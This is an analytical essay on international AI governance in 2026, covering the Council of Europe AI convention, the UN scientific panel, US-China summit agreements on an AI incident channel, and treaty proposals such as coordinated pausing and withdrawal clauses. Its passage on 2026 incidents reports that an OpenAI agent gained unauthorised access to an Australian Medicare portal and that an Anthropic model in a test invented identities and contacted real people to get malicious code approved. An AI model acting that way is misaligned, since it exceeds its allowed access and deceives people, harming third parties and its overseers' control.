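The rules on private companies were the hardest to agree on. The United States wanted a treaty that covered only public bodies, and the EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the convention fully covers public authorities and companies that act for them, and each party declares how it will deal with other companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway will apply the convention's principles directly to these companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", a vaguer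 commitment.

Ten of the convention's 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, signed on the first day, and the other eleven took almost two years to follow. The EU ratified in May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No other ratification appeared on the October list, so the convention was not in force.

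The EU counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council members, because it is not a member. At least three of the others must therefore come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain. There is also a waiting period of at least three months, so if four suitable countries had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

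Most of the convention's early signatories build no frontier models, and the United States signed under an administration that has since left office. Once the convention is in force, governments will report on their actions at a conference of the parties and are to settle disputes by negotiation. These arrangements resemble those in the treaties on hazardous chemicals and nuclear accidents, which governments accepted because the duties were light.

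### The UN's panel and dialogue

The two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 have even less to do than the convention's parties. The scientific panel's forty members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year. Their reports should inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

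Both bodies cover only non-military AI. Neither can examine a model, demand information from a company or start treaty negotiations. The Vienna resolution on ozone gave UNEP's director the task of starting talks on a stricter treaty, but nobody has that task for AI.

The United States opposed the panel anyway. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The majority could go ahead without American support because the panel binds nobody, but for the same reason Washington can ignore it with few consequences.

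The panel might still produce evidence that rival governments accept, as the international assessments did for ozone. Chatham House doubts this, partly because governments no longer agree on what counts as credible evidence, and partly because companies do most of the technical testing. The second problem looks more serious, because the panel depends on developers for facts about unreleased models, whereas any country with the right instruments could measure ozone over Antarctica. Chatham House also thinks the UN is too slow and lacks the technical capacity to keep up, and that its search for consensus weakens whatever it negotiates.

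### Washington and Beijing in 2026

China belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the convention, so it has dealt with the United States on AI mostly through leaders' meetings. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

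Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the summit's new consultation channels were.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) notes that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, reported "no specific new AI developments". But in a fact sheet published late that Friday night, the White House said the two governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

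China published nearly the same words in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items. Because the texts match, this is the best-documented AI agreement between the two governments in 2026, but it contains very little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

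The accounts differ even on vocabulary. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention this agreement. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi suggested during the visit that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The list leaves out this proposal, and the agreed items provide for discussing risks but not for preventing them.

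The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. They agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

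AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of that agreement from Bessent. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement when a drone picks its own target, while the second would permit the drone to do so without it as long as a person had ordered the operation. The second version would also require almost no change from the two armed forces.

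A written text would settle which version they meant, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It is weaker than the 2024 nuclear understanding, which both governments put in writing. It is also hard to reconcile with American resistance that month to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

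### What each power says it wants

Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Chatham House, much like Leicht, attributes the American position to Washington's power to regulate its companies at home.

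Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control and for China and the United States to cooperate on its risks. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. China also gives up little by taking its public position while the United States refuses general rules. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that China trails by about seven months. A country that is behind may gain from any limit that slows the leader.

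The EU wants binding rules that cover private companies, and it has ratified the only treaty that might cover them. But it has little to offer the United States or China in return for their consent. It has few frontier developers, and Chatham House finds that its AI rules have not yet spread abroad as its earlier technology laws did.

Intergovernmentalists predict that either common rules will go no further than the least willing major power accepts, or that power will stay out. The agreements so far match this prediction. The United States got a looser convention but has not ratified it. The UN panel went ahead without the United States and binds no country. The September list includes a dialogue and a hotline but none of the joint prevention that Xi had proposed.

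This is an easy test to pass, because any agreement between two governments needs the consent of both, and almost any theory expects first steps to be modest. Which power is least willing also depends on the subject. The United States is more reluctant about general rules and China about inspections, so an agreement that satisfies both would have to be narrow and require no access to either side's laboratories, and the incident channel meets both conditions.

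The channel came through the Treasury as part of wider diplomacy over trade and security. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the channel in the meetings with Chinese officials that prepared for the September summit. There is no sign that the AI summits or the institutes' network prompted it. That counts against spillover theory, though the two governments could still use the institutes' methods when deciding what to report.

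The American position moved a little in 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump at first dismissed fears of catastrophe from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering to help the United States win. Within weeks the two governments agreed to talk about risks, and by November Trump accepted the need for some guardrails, though he had not accepted a rule.

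### AI and the conditions that mattered elsewhere

Among the earlier regimes, the one condition that separated efforts that produced treaties from those that failed was how much the leading states had to give up. For AI, how much they would have to give up depends on the proposed rule.

| Possible rule | What the United States and China would give up | How a rival could check it | Closest earlier case |
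|---|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about serious AI incidents | Little, apart from embarrassment | Partly, since a victim may notice the harm | Nuclear accidents |
| Keep a human involved in major military operations | Little | Hardly at all | Autonomous weapons principles |
| Test models to a common standard before release | Some time, and secrecy if foreigners do the testing | Only with access to the models | Bank capital |
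| Limit the computing power used for training | Possibly the lead, or the chance to catch up | Partly, because buildings are visible but their use is not | Naval limits of 1922 |

Governments have begun with the top two rows of the table, as the earlier cases would suggest. Most treaty proposals concern the last row, where the major powers seem to have a lot to lose by agreeing. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a prize that the United States and China both believe could give the winner an unmatched advantage.

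This trade-off can change. CFC producers gave up little in 1987 because they expected to have substitutes. Binding AI limits could likewise become easier to accept if safer training methods cost developers little or if an unrestricted race became frightening enough. By December 2026, neither had happened on a scale that changed the two governments' policies.

**Verification** is also poor for the strictest rules. A state can see large data centres from space and try to count the chips that go into them, but it cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Chips that record their own use could help. Finke describes a more ambitious system, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key, but he assumes in his analysis that no such system exists. Without one,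 a state's main reason to keep its promise would be to protect its reputation, as it was for the nuclear powers during the moratorium of 1958.

The concentration of supply is the most favourable condition for a binding agreement. A handful of companies in two countries build the strongest models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them. Most international regimes have had more suppliers to monitor. The ozone negotiators also dealt with a small number of producers, and they used trade restrictions to get other countries to join.

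American chip controls do not reward cooperation as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. A country that joined the protocol regained normal trade, but the United States restricts chips to keep China behind, whatever China promises about safety. It tightened the controls again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. China therefore cannot gain better access to chips by accepting a safety rule, and it has a strong reason to make its own. Bessent noted that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, although he thought Chinese chips were many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will no longer be able to offer chips in return for a limit.

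The United States could conceivably relax some controls on chip exports if China accepted checks on large data centres, much as France once accepted high farm prices in return for access to the German market. But Trump's officials say that the restrictions and the AI talks are separate, and any American government would have to explain to Congress why it was selling better chips to a rival.

The incidents of 2026 are the obvious candidates for a triggering event. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for the health scheme Medicare. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). In a British test, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned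 from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for stricter regulation.

The Medicare breach resembles Chernobyl in that a foreign government found out late about something that had crossed its border. A treaty like the one on nuclear accidents would have required the United States to tell Australia. The new channel would not have helped, because it connects only Washington and Beijing.

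It differs in the amount of harm. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor, and no incident had done serious, visible damage to both leading powers. A notification channel is about what we would expect after scares of this size. Even after Chernobyl, the only treaties that came quickly were on reporting and assistance. However, both leaders also had trade deals to celebrate at the September summit, and they may have wanted something to announce on AI regardless of what had happened that summer.

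The remaining conditions are less informative. No international secretariat is responsible for preparing a treaty on frontier AI. The first company pledges are only three years old, while the hazardous chemicals scheme took nine years to become a treaty, so it is too early to call the AI pledges a failure.

### Proposals that build on voluntary work

Some proposals would turn present practice into binding limits step by step. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) starts with the tests that developers already run. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some work, and other developers would pause related work once notified. They would resume when they had adequate safeguards. The paper offers four versions of this scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree on the conditions in advance.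 In the third, they share an auditor, and in the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

The design is appealing because it uses the companies' own thresholds. But every major developer must take part, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The fourth version would also need matching laws in the United States and China, since otherwise a company could be legally required to pause while its foreign competitors continued. The scheme's last step therefore faces the same problem as a treaty.

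*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries move from voluntary disclosure to verified limits. Its main rule is a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. Finke points out that such a ceiling would slow progress but not stop it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The ceiling would have to fall over time to have the same effect, and governments would have to renegotiate a rule they had only just accepted.

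In his own paper, Finke asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed it and that a few less advanced countries have not. He thinks that before they join, governments will want to know how they can get out, particularly because their views of AI may change quickly. He surveyed nine earlier treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave.

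He compares several ways of relaxing the limit:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify, but developers could spend the wait preparing to race when it arrives.
- **A council of experts** could judge when the danger had fallen. Governments might disagree with the council, however, and might not join if its verdict bound them.
- **A list of technical problems** that researchers must solve first would be more exact, but nobody yet knows which solutions would be enough.

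He recommends combining a fixed-term limit with a right to withdraw. During the term, a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is shorter than usual, since only about 28 percent of agreements in a study of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less.

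Existing voluntary work would be most useful to the new organisation. The institutes' joint methods could help it measure whether models had become safer, and company safety frameworks already pair dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. The chemicals treaty took over a working procedure in a similar way. But the institutes wrote their methods without China, and the gaps in their joint guide would matter for the organisation's work.

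Leicht and Chatham House would object that no design can help while Washington and Beijing do not want an agreement. Finke partly accepts this, because he assumes that the agreement's signatories already fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. As evidence, he cites a statement on extinction risk signed by many leading AI figures in both countries. That statement reflects the beliefs of researchers and company heads, but Trump and Xi would have to sign the agreement. The proposals are therefore better read as drafts for a time when leaders have changed their minds. Such drafts can matter. The partial test ban also began as a draft that one side was not ready to accept.

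Finke's withdrawal clause would let states leave on four months' notice, an escape similar to the competitor clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. It is better than the companies' version because a government would have to announce its departure and say why. But if the clause is loose enough to persuade Washington and Beijing to sign, either may use it at the first sign that the other is ahead.
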